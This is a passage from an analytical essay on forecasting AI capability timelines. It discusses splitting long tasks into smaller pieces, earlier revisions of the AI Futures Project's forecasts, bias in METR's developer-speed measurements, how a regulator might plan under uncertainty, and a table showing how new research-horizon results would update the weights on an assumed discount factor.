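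The same post gives a reason to be wary of discounting long tasks in particular. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a month-long software project usually consists of smaller jobs that different people can do. If AI agents could divide any project into 80-hour pieces, they would only need to get from 27 hours to 80, which would take 5.6 months instead of 9.5. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole. Research projects may be especially hard to divide, since the result of one experiment often determines whether the next is worth doing.

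The AI Futures Project has moved its dates earlier several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026 his median was November 2027, and by November 2026 he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that a forecaster is giving new evidence too little weight.

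Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that progress was about 70–90% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. A year earlier, the eight-hour horizons for which ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments did not arrive. The August 2026 forecasts look too cautious mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they may still prove better than those that replaced them.

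Measurements of real work can also be biased. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up to its trial of how AI affects software developers' speed. Some developers declined to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. The follow-up therefore missed some of the largest gains. A forecaster who used its raw result to discount coding benchmarks would have discounted them too much.

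How much harm a mistake does depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator assumes an $r$ of 0.5 and plans for June 2028. If the true value is 1, the milestone arrives in September 2027, when the regulator has had only half the expected time to prepare. If the regulator makes the opposite mistake, the rules are ready about nine months early. When being late is worse, the regulator should plan for an early date in the range, such as the date by which the milestone has a 25% chance of arriving. Raising $r$ as a precaution would have a similar effect on the plan, but it would make the forecast less accurate, and other people may use the forecast for decisions where being early is worse.

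### Letting new results change the discount

New results can gradually replace the assumptions about $r$. Suppose that coding horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months for six months, a rise of 1.67 doublings. Over the same six months, researchers give old and new models the same unpublished research problems, have experts grade the work without knowing which model did it, and find that the research horizon has risen by one doubling. Because each value of $r$ implies a different rise, this result changes how likely each value is. The table shows the new weights for a rough test and for one twice as precise, assuming normally distributed errors.

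| Assumed $r$ | Predicted rise, in doublings | Weight before | Weight after, standard error 0.5 | Weight after, standard error 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 25% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 1.17 | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 25% | 21% | 8% |

The rough test hardly changes the forecast, while the precise one almost rules out both extremes. Neither test can distinguish 0.7 from 0.5, because the result falls exactly halfway between the predictions for 0.7 and 0.5. Another six months of the same growth would double the gap between those predictions.
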